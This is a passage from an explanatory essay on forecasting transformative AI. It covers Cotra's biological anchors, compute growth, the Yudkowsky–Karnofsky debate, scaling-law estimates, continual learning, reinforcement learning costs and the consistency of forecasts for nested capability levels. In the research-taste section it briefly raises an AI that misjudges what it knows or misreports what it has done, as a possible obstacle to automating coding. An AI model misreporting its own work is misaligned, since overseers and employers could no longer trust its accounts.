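She thought the model's probabilities could be too high for the next few years, because data, testing or regulation might hold developers back even if they could afford the computation. She thought those for the distant future were probably too low, because by then somebody would have found a different way to build transformative AI.

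The forecast's computation barely depends on its target. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. The brain estimate is the same whether the target is an AI that matches the median worker or one that matches the best researcher, because differences between people's brains are too small to show up on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. The method is therefore poorly suited to estimating the gap between neighboring capability levels. Only *H* could differ between targets, if the higher target includes work that a system can learn only from slow feedback.

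### What a longer horizon costs in years

Cotra considered effective horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Training compute is proportional to it in the formula, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute. For the brain-sized network above, lengthening each data point from one second to about 17 minutes raises the training compute from 10²⁹ to 10³² operations, and lengthening it to 12 days raises it to 10³⁵.

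The delay that this causes depends on how fast effective compute is growing:

| Growth of effective compute | Delay from a thousandfold longer horizon |
|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Kwa's starting rate) | 2.7 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 7.5 years |
| 1.74-fold a year (the same, with spending at its limit) | 12.5 years |

The same disagreement about how a network has to learn could therefore put two forecasters more than a decade apart under Cotra's assumptions and less than three years apart under Kwa's. If growth slows around 2030, as in several forecasts from earlier sections, the disagreement will again matter more for any requirement that developers have not met by then.

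Cotra's effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs to get each useful signal during training. It is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished model can do. A model trained to predict the next word gets a signal from every word, which is a fraction of a subjective second, but it may still learn enough to complete a task that takes a person hours.

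Scott Alexander seems to conflate the two in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. But that anchor was a forecast about what a brain-sized network could learn from short feedback, not a forecast that AI would be transformative once it could do short tasks. If anything, METR's results support the anchor, because models trained mostly on next-word prediction have reached time horizons of many hours.

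The evidence is hard to interpret because developers now also train models with reinforcement learning, in which a reward may come only at the end of a long attempt. An attempt of 10,000 words is about 48 minutes at three or four words per subjective second, which would put it at the lower end of Cotra's medium range. Today's models have learned from both short and medium horizons, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed to their ability to do long tasks.

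### Cotra's revision and the growth since 2020

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had become more confident that training with short horizons could be enough, and AI had improved surprisingly quickly. She had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, so part of the ten-year change came from an easier target rather than new evidence about AI. As reasons for a later date, she considered regulation and the size of the investments that developers would need.

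The larger error was in the growth rates. According to Alexander, who relies on a 2025 review by John Crox using Epoch AI's data, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 calculated above, presumably because Cotra expected an early surge in spending before 2025.) The measured growth combines a 3.6-fold annual increase in training compute with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms.

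The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020 and assumes constant growth, so it leaves out the early surge and the later limits.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years after 2020 at 2.5-fold growth | Years after 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 9 | 23 | 9 |
| Genome | 10 | 25 | 10 |
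| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 29 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 14 | 35 | 14 |
| Evolution | 18 | 45 | 17 |

At 2.5-fold growth, developers reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2049, very close to Cotra's median. At the measured rate, they reach it in 2031. The short and long horizons are more than 12 years apart at 2.5-fold growth and five years apart at the measured rate. Alexander writes that the choice of horizon matters little compared with factors that compound every year. That is fair at the measured rate, but the choice mattered a good deal in a forecast with Cotra's own growth rates.

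The table also allows a modest test of the anchors. If the measured rate is right, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor around 2025, yet no AI has had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra therefore seems to have been right to give that anchor little weight. The other anchors remain untested, since effective compute should not reach the next one until around 2029.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was too low

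According to Alexander, Cotra assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the amount by which she underestimated effective compute. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. Most of the remaining gap arose because developers ran their largest training runs for longer, which she had not modeled.

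Cotra relied mainly on one study, which measured how much computation it took to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019 it took about 44 times less, which means the requirement halved roughly every 16 months, an improvement of almost 70% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on image recognition, where success is easy to measure, but nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement.

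This argument was reasonable, but the adjustment went the wrong way. Alexander cites later research in which measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between tasks. It is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and fast on hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. Cotra also wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on this component of the model's four main ones.

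More recent estimates are higher, but they measure progress in catching up with a level of capability that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the usual figure of a threefold gain a year, which comes from pretraining data for 2012 to 2023. For models released between 2023 and 2025, and with later stages of training included, it finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A developer trying to reach a new level cannot learn from a model that has already reached it, so it would be unsafe to use a factor of 60 to forecast when the next level will arrive.

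The mistake also affected the width of the forecast. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who called the model overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Cotra had spread her uncertainty over 13 orders of magnitude of training compute, from a lifetime to the whole of evolution, but had almost no uncertainty about the rates used to convert that compute into dates. As a result, the median forecast of 2026 falls in a part of her distribution that she gave less than a 10% chance.

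### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to brain-based anchors in general. He argued that the brain provides no useful information about the resources AI will need, because machines use resources differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will match people once computers have a supply of 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He claimed that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters overlook this only because they know so little about how either turns computation into intelligence.

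The computing power developers need depends on how much they know. Forecasting a date therefore requires a forecast of computing power, a forecast of knowledge, and an estimate of how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Moravec could extrapolate computing power but had no way to estimate the other two. Cotra's model accounts for knowledge by halving the computation required every two to three years, but Yudkowsky did not believe that discoveries steadily reduce the computation an existing method needs. By his reckoning, the same rate would imply that a network without transformers or any other technique invented after 2017 could match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the computation. It would also imply that 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with eight to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used.

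He also thought the estimate would predictably be too high. Someone in 1960 who knew nothing about designing minds might have had to repeat evolution to build one. Gradient descent later reduced the estimated compute by some ten orders of magnitude, and he thought further discoveries would probably reduce it again. He expected developers who lacked the compute for one method to look for another that needed less, so the first AGI would use a method whose compute requirements Cotra had not estimated.

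### Whether the estimate is an upper bound

The main reply to this objection is that the report was meant to set a limit on the date, not to describe how developers would build transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes Cotra's argument that once developers can afford to build it by one route, someone has plausibly already built it by that route or a cheaper one. New methods can then only make the date earlier. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, calls the report's estimate a soft upper bound.

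The expensive route gives an upper bound only if it works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further improvements, would probably be enough. Models have since gone far beyond the real GPT-4, which favors Karnofsky, though they did so partly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than size alone. This progress does not show whether such methods can supply every ability that the higher targets require.

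Karnofsky's reading answers much of the criticism of the report, but it makes the forecast less informative. An upper bound of about 2050 is compatible with both 2027 and 2045, and gives no reason to prefer either. Cotra herself went further and recommended treating the results as a rough central estimate, because unmodeled delays might offset the cheaper routes. Yudkowsky admits in his dialogue that there is some tension in his position too, because if biological estimates are uninformative, they cannot also show that the forecast is too late. He replies that these are two separate opinions, and that his view that the forecast is too late comes from his own model of AI progress.

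Yudkowsky also pointed out that the report's median was 30 years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Fitting that pattern is weak evidence against any particular calculation. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the pattern only loosely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that some people who used the same report had medians of 15 years or less. But the range of those medians also suggests that each date depended much more on the person than on the anchors.

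The argument resumed in 2026. Alexander thinks Cotra's approach has held up well, because progress has come mostly from more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the paradigm did change, with models that improve their answers by computing for longer when in use. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. One commenter on the paper objects that computing for longer soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

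They also disagree about the averaging. Alexander says that the strangest anchors cancel out, and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date as all six. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* replies that if an economist's forecast included a 10% chance each of the Second Coming and of help from aliens, nobody would trust the middle of it just because the two extremes balanced. David Roodman had already made the report's combining of different anchors his main criticism when he reviewed a draft in April 2020, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

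The comparison with aliens is unfair, since evolution did produce intelligence, and the computation it used is a sensible upper bound for an uninformed search. But Cotra gave this bound a 10% weight in an average, which treats it as a 10% chance that developers would really need about 10⁴¹ operations. That is much harder to defend than using it only as a limit. Yudkowsky's objection seems right about the anchors as estimates of how much computation AI will actually need, but less convincing against using effective compute to measure progress. That measure has proved useful, and the AI Futures Project kept it while replacing the biological requirements with ones based on measured time horizons.

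### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed another alternative to basing estimates on the brain, which they called the direct approach. It estimates how much training a language model would need to write text of a given length that is indistinguishable from a person's. If nobody could tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model could do at least the part of the scientists' work that ends up in the papers.

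The calculation uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They give the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), as a function of training compute. Some of this error is unavoidable, because human writing is itself unpredictable. The rest, the reducible error *e*, measures how far the model's writing differs statistically from human writing. An ideal judge gains *e* units of evidence per token on average, so

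length needed to detect the model ≈ ln(odds the judge requires) / *e*

A judge who wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, the reducible error of its Chinchilla model is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only about nine tokens to identify the model's writing. Human judges are much less perceptive, so the method multiplies this length by a factor that is hard to measure.

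This approach doesn't use the brain, but its forecast still depends strongly on task length. Under published scaling laws, reducible error is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of training compute. To stay undetected for ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the error, and so about six orders of magnitude more compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a forecaster who requires a convincing 10,000-word paper will give a date about six years later than one who requires only 1,000 words. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer horizon adds only one order of magnitude of compute, although her horizon describes the training signal, not the finished work.

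Measured performance on longer tasks has required less additional compute than the direct approach implies. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute makes METR's time horizon about 2.8 times as long, which implies that a tenfold longer task takes only 2.2 orders of magnitude more compute. One reason for the difference is that a model can complete a job without doing it exactly as a person would. A program that passes its tests is useful even if any programmer could see that a machine wrote it. The direct approach is therefore best understood as an upper bound, as in Karnofsky's reading of the anchors, and that bound holds only for work that a model can learn by imitating text. A long scientific paper gives its conclusions but leaves out most of the failed experiments and changes of mind behind them, so a model could in principle learn to write convincing papers without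 learning to do the research.

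## Whether today's training methods reach the level

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which they call pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining alone may not teach a model to do research, and forecasters disagree about which capability levels the two methods can reach together. If the methods cannot reach a level, forecasters cannot date it from growth in effective compute alone, and must also estimate how long developers will take to find a new method.

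### Three positions and their targets

The most optimistic view, held by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is that language models with more reinforcement learning will reach nearly every cognitive target. According to Sarma and colleagues, he reasons that models that are good at coding and research help to produce the next generation, which is better at both. In early 2025, he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In January 2026, he estimated that AI would need another one to two years to reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields.

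Others expect present methods to reach the Automated Coder (AC), and perhaps the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but think the higher targets may need something new. Daniel Kokotajlo is close to this position, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has recently moved to it. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that by November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintains his old objection to short timelines, that models lack basic learning abilities, and calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He moved his date because he now expects AI research to be automated first and to produce the remaining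 capabilities soon afterward.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Patel that agents able to work like an employee were about a decade away, because current agents could not learn continually and had several other weaknesses. But he expected researchers to fix these weaknesses one by one without abandoning language models.

The third position is that human-level AI needs a different architecture or a different way of learning. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, argues that language models have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. His alternative learns abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next word. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected in a 2025 interview that language models learn to predict what people would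 say, not what will happen. He wants systems that learn continually from their own experience, with no separate training phase. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, said the same year that models generalize far worse than people and that scaling up the current approach would not fix this.

| Forecaster | Target | Date | Statement made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI at Nobel laureate level in several fields | 2027 or very early 2028 | January 2026 |
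| Kokotajlo | SAR | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Karpathy | Agents that can work like an employee | About 2035 | October 2025 |
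| Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | November 2025 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | Several years "if not a decade", perhaps much longer | October 2024 |

The SAR date is from Lifland and colleagues. The other dates for Kokotajlo and Erdil are from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The last three rows are old for this field, though LeCun, at least, has not changed his mind about the method.

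Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. LeCun's forecast is about human-level AI, so it could be right even if a language model replaced every programmer at Anthropic next year. A late date also doesn't imply doubts about the architecture. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is based more on the slow accumulation of computing power and real-world data than on such doubts.

Coding agents built with present methods already do much of the work an AC would do, so it is much harder than it was two years ago to argue that even an AC needs a new architecture. The dispute is now mostly about the capability levels above AC.

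Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects those levels to arrive almost together. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a brain-like learning method that nobody has yet found, not from language models. He expects this method to need surprisingly little computing power and to go from unimpressive results to superintelligence very quickly. If he is right, progress toward an AC is little evidence of when superintelligence will arrive, because the two depend on different methods.

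### Continual learning

Developers normally fix a language model's parameters when training ends. After that, the model can take in new information only from the text in its context, including any notes it rereads. After six months in a job, an employee has habits and judgment that she never wrote down, while a model in the same job would have gained only its notes. Continual learning would let experience change the model itself.

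Training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then retested it on older questions. When they updated all of its parameters, its score on the older questions fell by 89%. With a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, it fell by 71%. When they updated only the parts of a special memory layer that the new facts activated most, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as many new facts.

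That is progress on an easy version of the problem, since much of what an employee learns is harder to state and test than facts are. An 11% loss would also accumulate if it recurred with every batch of new material.

Kokotajlo finds only two of the supposed limitations of present methods especially plausible, and one of them is continual learning. He is unimpressed by most of the others because researchers have overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. According to the AI Futures Project, he thought in December 2025 that progress so far might cover only a small fraction of the distance to human level, but that human-level continual learning might be only a few years away.

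How much continual learning matters depends on the target. Some targets require it by definition. Patel, for example, once gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) nearly requires it, because top experts keep learning and a system that couldn't would fall behind them at some tasks. An AC needs it much less, because programmers already keep most of what they know about a project in code, tests and documents, which a model can read in seconds, and the company can retrain the model whenever it likes.

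### Learning from little data

The other limitation Kokotajlo considers plausible is data efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 100,000 times as much text. The comparison is imperfect because the model knows far more facts than any child, and the child also learns from seeing, touching and moving. But even a large correction for these differences would leave a gap of several orders of magnitude.

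*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. Kim and colleagues combined larger models, stronger safeguards against memorization and groups of models that pool their predictions. They estimated that this combination could match a standard method with about a fifth of the data. A fivefold reduction is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about a seventh of the gap in data between Llama and the child. They worked with only 200 million tokens, so the reduction may be different at the scale of a leading model.

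Data efficiency becomes more valuable as text runs out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate more text, and this works well for mathematics and code because software can check the results. Eli Lifland, who thinks data shortages could delay the AC a little, is most concerned about fields where such synthetic data isn't fully reliable.

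A different kind of data efficiency is working out something new within a single session. The instruction-free games in ARC-AGI-3 test this, and the rapid rise in scores during 2026 suggests models are getting better at it, even though their parameters stay fixed during play. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. That would be a harder test, since many of those games take dozens of hours and reward players for remembering what they learned at the start.

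Data efficiency matters least for coding, where examples are plentiful and software can score the results. It matters more for research taste, because a researcher may make only a few major decisions a year, and it matters most for jobs in which nobody records the work.

### Other abilities said to be missing

LeCun's list of missing abilities includes planning and a model of the world. Critics also point to failures on problems unlike those in the training data and to inconsistent reasoning over many steps. Sarma and colleagues' evidence for these failures dates from 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. They also cite research in which abilities that seemed to appear suddenly had improved smoothly when measured more finely. An ability that looks absent may therefore be improving steadily but still be too weak for anyone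 to notice.

Research taste may be an example. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matches "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Present training methods work best on such tasks, so the result may not extend to choosing a research direction. Halstead also thinks a less technical problem, which he calls "epistemics and alignment", could delay an AC. A company could not lay off its programmers if the AI that replaced them misjudged what it knew or misreported what it had done.

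### Automating AI research without either ability

Kokotajlo's most important argument is that AI could automate AI research without human-level continual learning or data efficiency. He imagines much larger versions of today's systems, trained on far more varied tasks, including many that take far longer. Such systems would have substitutes for both abilities:

- **For data efficiency, numbers.** A company runs many copies of a model and can train the next version on what all of them experienced. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, a thousand copies can collect them in the time that a person needs for his own.
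- **For continual learning, notes and retraining.** A model can keep and search very large collections of files. The company can also update its parameters regularly, and can quickly build new training tasks for whatever skill it turns out to lack.

AI would then speed up research enough for human or AI researchers to find the new methods soon afterward. On this view, present methods only have to produce AI capable enough to help find the methods that replace them.

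AI research is a favorable case for the first substitute, because the company owns all the records and many of the results are numerical. But each of the thousand copies needs its own experience to learn from. A thousand bug fixes cost little, but the company cannot afford a thousand large training runs, so for those the copies have to learn from the same few results that human researchers see. The substitute is therefore weakest for the expensive decisions that most distinguish an SAR from an AC.

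METR's study of Anthropic supports the first half of Kokotajlo's argument, since AI seems to have sped up research a great deal without anyone having solved continual learning. But most of the help so far has gone to human researchers, who still supply the lasting memory and judgment, so the study cannot show that the substitutes for continual learning would be enough without those researchers. His argument seems convincing for the AC and plausible but unproven for the SAR.

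### Why reinforcement learning raised the pace

The training method also affects how quickly developers approach a level it can reach. Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024, and Kokotajlo's leading explanation in December 2025 was that companies had begun using much more reinforcement learning. He thought this more likely than that horizons had begun climbing toward infinity, because scores on other benchmarks were also rising faster, and nobody expects those to grow faster than exponentially.

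Reinforcement learning helped partly because it rewards success. A model trained only on text sees finished work, whereas one that attempts a task has to notice its own mistakes and recover from them, which long tasks require. It also learns to reason at length before it answers. And at first this training was so small a part of the total cost that developers could multiply it almost for free. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning starts at 1:

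| Reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute double the total training budget, and the third multiplies it by more than five. Once reinforcement learning takes most of the compute, it can grow no faster than the total budget, so Kokotajlo expected progress to fall back toward its long-run average.

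The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. He found that developers needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long about each question. He argued that developers could not afford many more increases of that size, because reinforcement learning was already approaching the cost of pretraining. Further gains would have to come from longer thinking, which users pay for every time they run the model. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

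Kokotajlo's model forecast the AC for 2034 if time horizons grew at their long-run pace, and for 2030 if they grew at the pace since 2024. Both forecasts assumed plain exponential growth and left his other parameters unchanged.

### Why longer tasks cost more to train on

If the reward is simply pass or fail and arrives at the end, an attempt gives the developer at most one bit of information, however long it takes. With a success rate of *p* and an attempt of *n* tokens,

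information per token = [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] / *n*

The bracket equals 1 when the model succeeds half of the time and only 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A task ten times as long therefore gives a tenth as much information per token, and less still if the model rarely succeeds at it. In pretraining, by contrast, every token is a small test of the model's predictions. (Cotra's effective horizon length expresses the same cost as experience per useful signal.)

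If horizons keep doubling every four months, the tasks at the edge of a model's ability will become eight times as long in a year. Training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year. A developer who trained only on tasks of that length, with attempts that lengthen in proportion, could therefore run fewer than half as many attempts each year as the year before. Time is also a constraint, because a model cannot learn from a week-long attempt until the week is over.

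Developers can avoid much of this by rewarding intermediate steps, dividing a project into parts that software can check, or training on tasks of a few hours and hoping that the skills carry over to tasks of a few weeks. People seem to transfer skills this way, since nobody practices thousands of year-long projects before completing one. Whether the trend in time horizons can continue with present methods depends largely on how well models can do the same.

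### Whether the slowdown came

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, but none had appeared eleven months later. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines, and in August the AI Futures Project still put the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index at 15 points a year. METR then found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the year is that forecasters had expected trends to slow, if anything, but the trends accelerated.

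Kokotajlo and Ord may still be right about the mechanism. Overall progress can stay fast while the gains from reinforcement learning fade if something else makes up the difference, perhaps AI's own contribution to research or larger pretraining runs. Halstead mentions rumors that developers had gains from pretraining in reserve that could push progress in 2026 above the trend. A slowdown could also arrive in 2027, within the period that Kokotajlo allowed.

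Benchmark scores for finished models reflect all of these causes at once. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has now published how its base models' ability to predict text has changed over time. Base models have had pretraining but no reinforcement learning, so these results could show how much of the recent progress comes from each. If base models are improving faster than before, a forecaster has less reason to worry about reinforcement learning reaching its limits.

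### What researchers expect

For its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The result is good evidence that many researchers doubt the first position, but a forecaster cannot use 76% as the probability that present methods will fail, because it is the share of respondents who expressed doubt. If the doubters on average saw a 20% chance of success and everyone else saw 70%, the group's average would be 32%, higher than the 24% implied by treating 76% as the probability of failure.

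The question also did not specify a capability level. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" with human-level robots in mind and still expect an AC within two years. Nor did the question make clear whether "scaling up" includes reinforcement learning on new kinds of tasks, which had only just become important. Most of the progress described above came after the survey. The AI Futures Project also cautions that most experts do not seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. A more useful survey would ask separately about the AC, SAR and TED-AI, and name the methods that count as current.

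### A breakthrough as a yearly chance

A forecaster who thinks a level needs a new method still has to date the method. The simplest way is to suppose that researchers have the same chance *h* of finding it each year. Then

P(found within *t* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ

and the median wait is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*). Kokotajlo raises the idea of treating new paradigms this way but does not propose a rate. Here are three:

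| Yearly chance | Median wait | Found within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 9% | 26% | 46% |
| 7% | 9.6 years | 20% | 52% | 77% |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 39% | 80% | 96% |

If the method has a 7% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about ten years, but there is a one-in-five chance that it arrives within three years and nearly a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 20. A forecaster who thinks a breakthrough is needed should therefore not rule out early dates.

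One way to justify a rate is to count earlier breakthroughs. Since 2012, AI has had perhaps four changes of method on the required scale: deep networks for images, transformers, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning for reasoning. If one in four such changes would supply the missing ability, then four changes in 14 years, or 0.29 a year, gives a rate of about 7% a year. But none of the four supplied continual learning, which suggests a lower share. At one in six, the rate is about 5% a year. These estimates depend on which changes are counted.

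The yearly chance of a solution can also be estimated from how long researchers have been looking for one. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and 37 years have passed without a full solution. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives a chance of 1 in (37 + 2), or 2.6%, for the next year. But most of the work is recent. If research effort has grown by 15% a year, the total so far equals only about seven years of work at today's level, and the same rule gives 1 in 9, or 11%. The 7% figure lies between these two estimates, which are about the strongest support it has.

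If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, the median wait is still ten years after five years without one, so the forecast date moves a year later with each year that passes. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should lower their estimate of it as the years pass without a breakthrough.

The wait also depends on how many breakthroughs the target requires. If it needs both continual learning and data efficiency, and researchers look for them separately with a 7% yearly chance of finding each, the median wait for both is 17 years. If one discovery would provide both, the median is still 9.6 years. Developers then need time to scale the method up. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and GPT-3 followed three years later.

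Automated research could shorten the wait considerably. Suppose the annual chance of discovery stays at 7% for two years, until AI takes over most AI research, and the rate of discovery then rises fourfold. (With Kwa's α of 0.2, a thousandfold increase in research labor would have about this effect.) The median wait falls from 9.6 years to 3.9, or to 2.8 if the rate rises tenfold. These figures illustrate the speedup Kokotajlo expects. Such a speedup also explains how Patel can believe that today's models lack essential abilities and still expect AI to match every kind of expert by 2030.

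Sarma and colleagues describe the view that present systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would overcome their own limits, because doing so takes conceptual leaps they cannot reliably make. The yearly chance of a breakthrough would then stay near 7% however many AI researchers a company ran. But a system with that weakness would not be an SAR, since the company would still need people to look for the new architecture. On this view, today's methods would stop somewhere between the AC and the SAR, and forecasts for the SAR and every level above it should add the wait for a breakthrough.

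## Combining linked levels and methods in one forecast

Forecasts for different capability levels can contradict one another if the forecaster adds time for a breakthrough only to the higher levels, or dates each level by a different method. Someone who publishes dates for several levels needs a way to make them consistent and to revise them all when there is news about one.

### The consistency rule

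If level B includes level A, as the Superhuman AI Researcher includes the Automated Coder, B can never be more likely than A to have arrived by a given date. A forecast can break this rule even if its medians are in the right order. Suppose someone gives A a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060, and gives B a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2050. A's chance of having arrived by 2050 is then lower than B's, which is impossible.

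Mistakes like this are easy to make when people forecast each level separately. A forecaster may think of obstacles that could delay A for decades, then forget them when forecasting B. If different people forecast the two levels, as in the surveys on high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, no one has to reconcile the two forecasts.

The rule shows that something is wrong but not which number to change. If a forecaster has given A a 50% chance by 2035 and B a 60% chance, lowering B to 50% satisfies the rule, but it also implies that B will have arrived by 2035 in every future in which A has, which the forecaster probably doesn't believe. It is safer to forecast the date of A and then the gap between A and B. The gap can't be negative, so the forecasts for A and B will always be consistent.

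### Why subtracting medians does not give the gap

Many people estimate the gap by subtracting one median from the other. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | A arrives | Gap | B arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research is easy to automate | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| Coding is easy to automate but judgment is not | 2032 | 10 years | 2042 |
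| Both levels need a new method | 2040 | 2 years | 2042 |

The median is 2032 for A and 2042 for B, a difference of ten years. But the median gap between A and B is two years, and only one of the three futures has a longer gap. With other numbers, the difference between the medians can be smaller than the median gap.

Averages don't have this problem. In the example, the average gap and the difference between the average dates are both four years and four months. But averages are of little use for AI forecasts because a small chance of a very late date can dominate them, and a small chance that the system is never built makes them infinite.

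### Two Metaculus questions and the gap between them

Since 2020, users of Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts, have been forecasting two versions of general AI. Anthony (2020) posted the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The harder one is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Both require a single system to pass several tests. The table takes the weak criteria from an older version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It takes the harder question's criteria from a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

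| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | An average of 90% on questions from many fields, and at least 75% in each field |
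| Programming | No requirement | 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer to each |
| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

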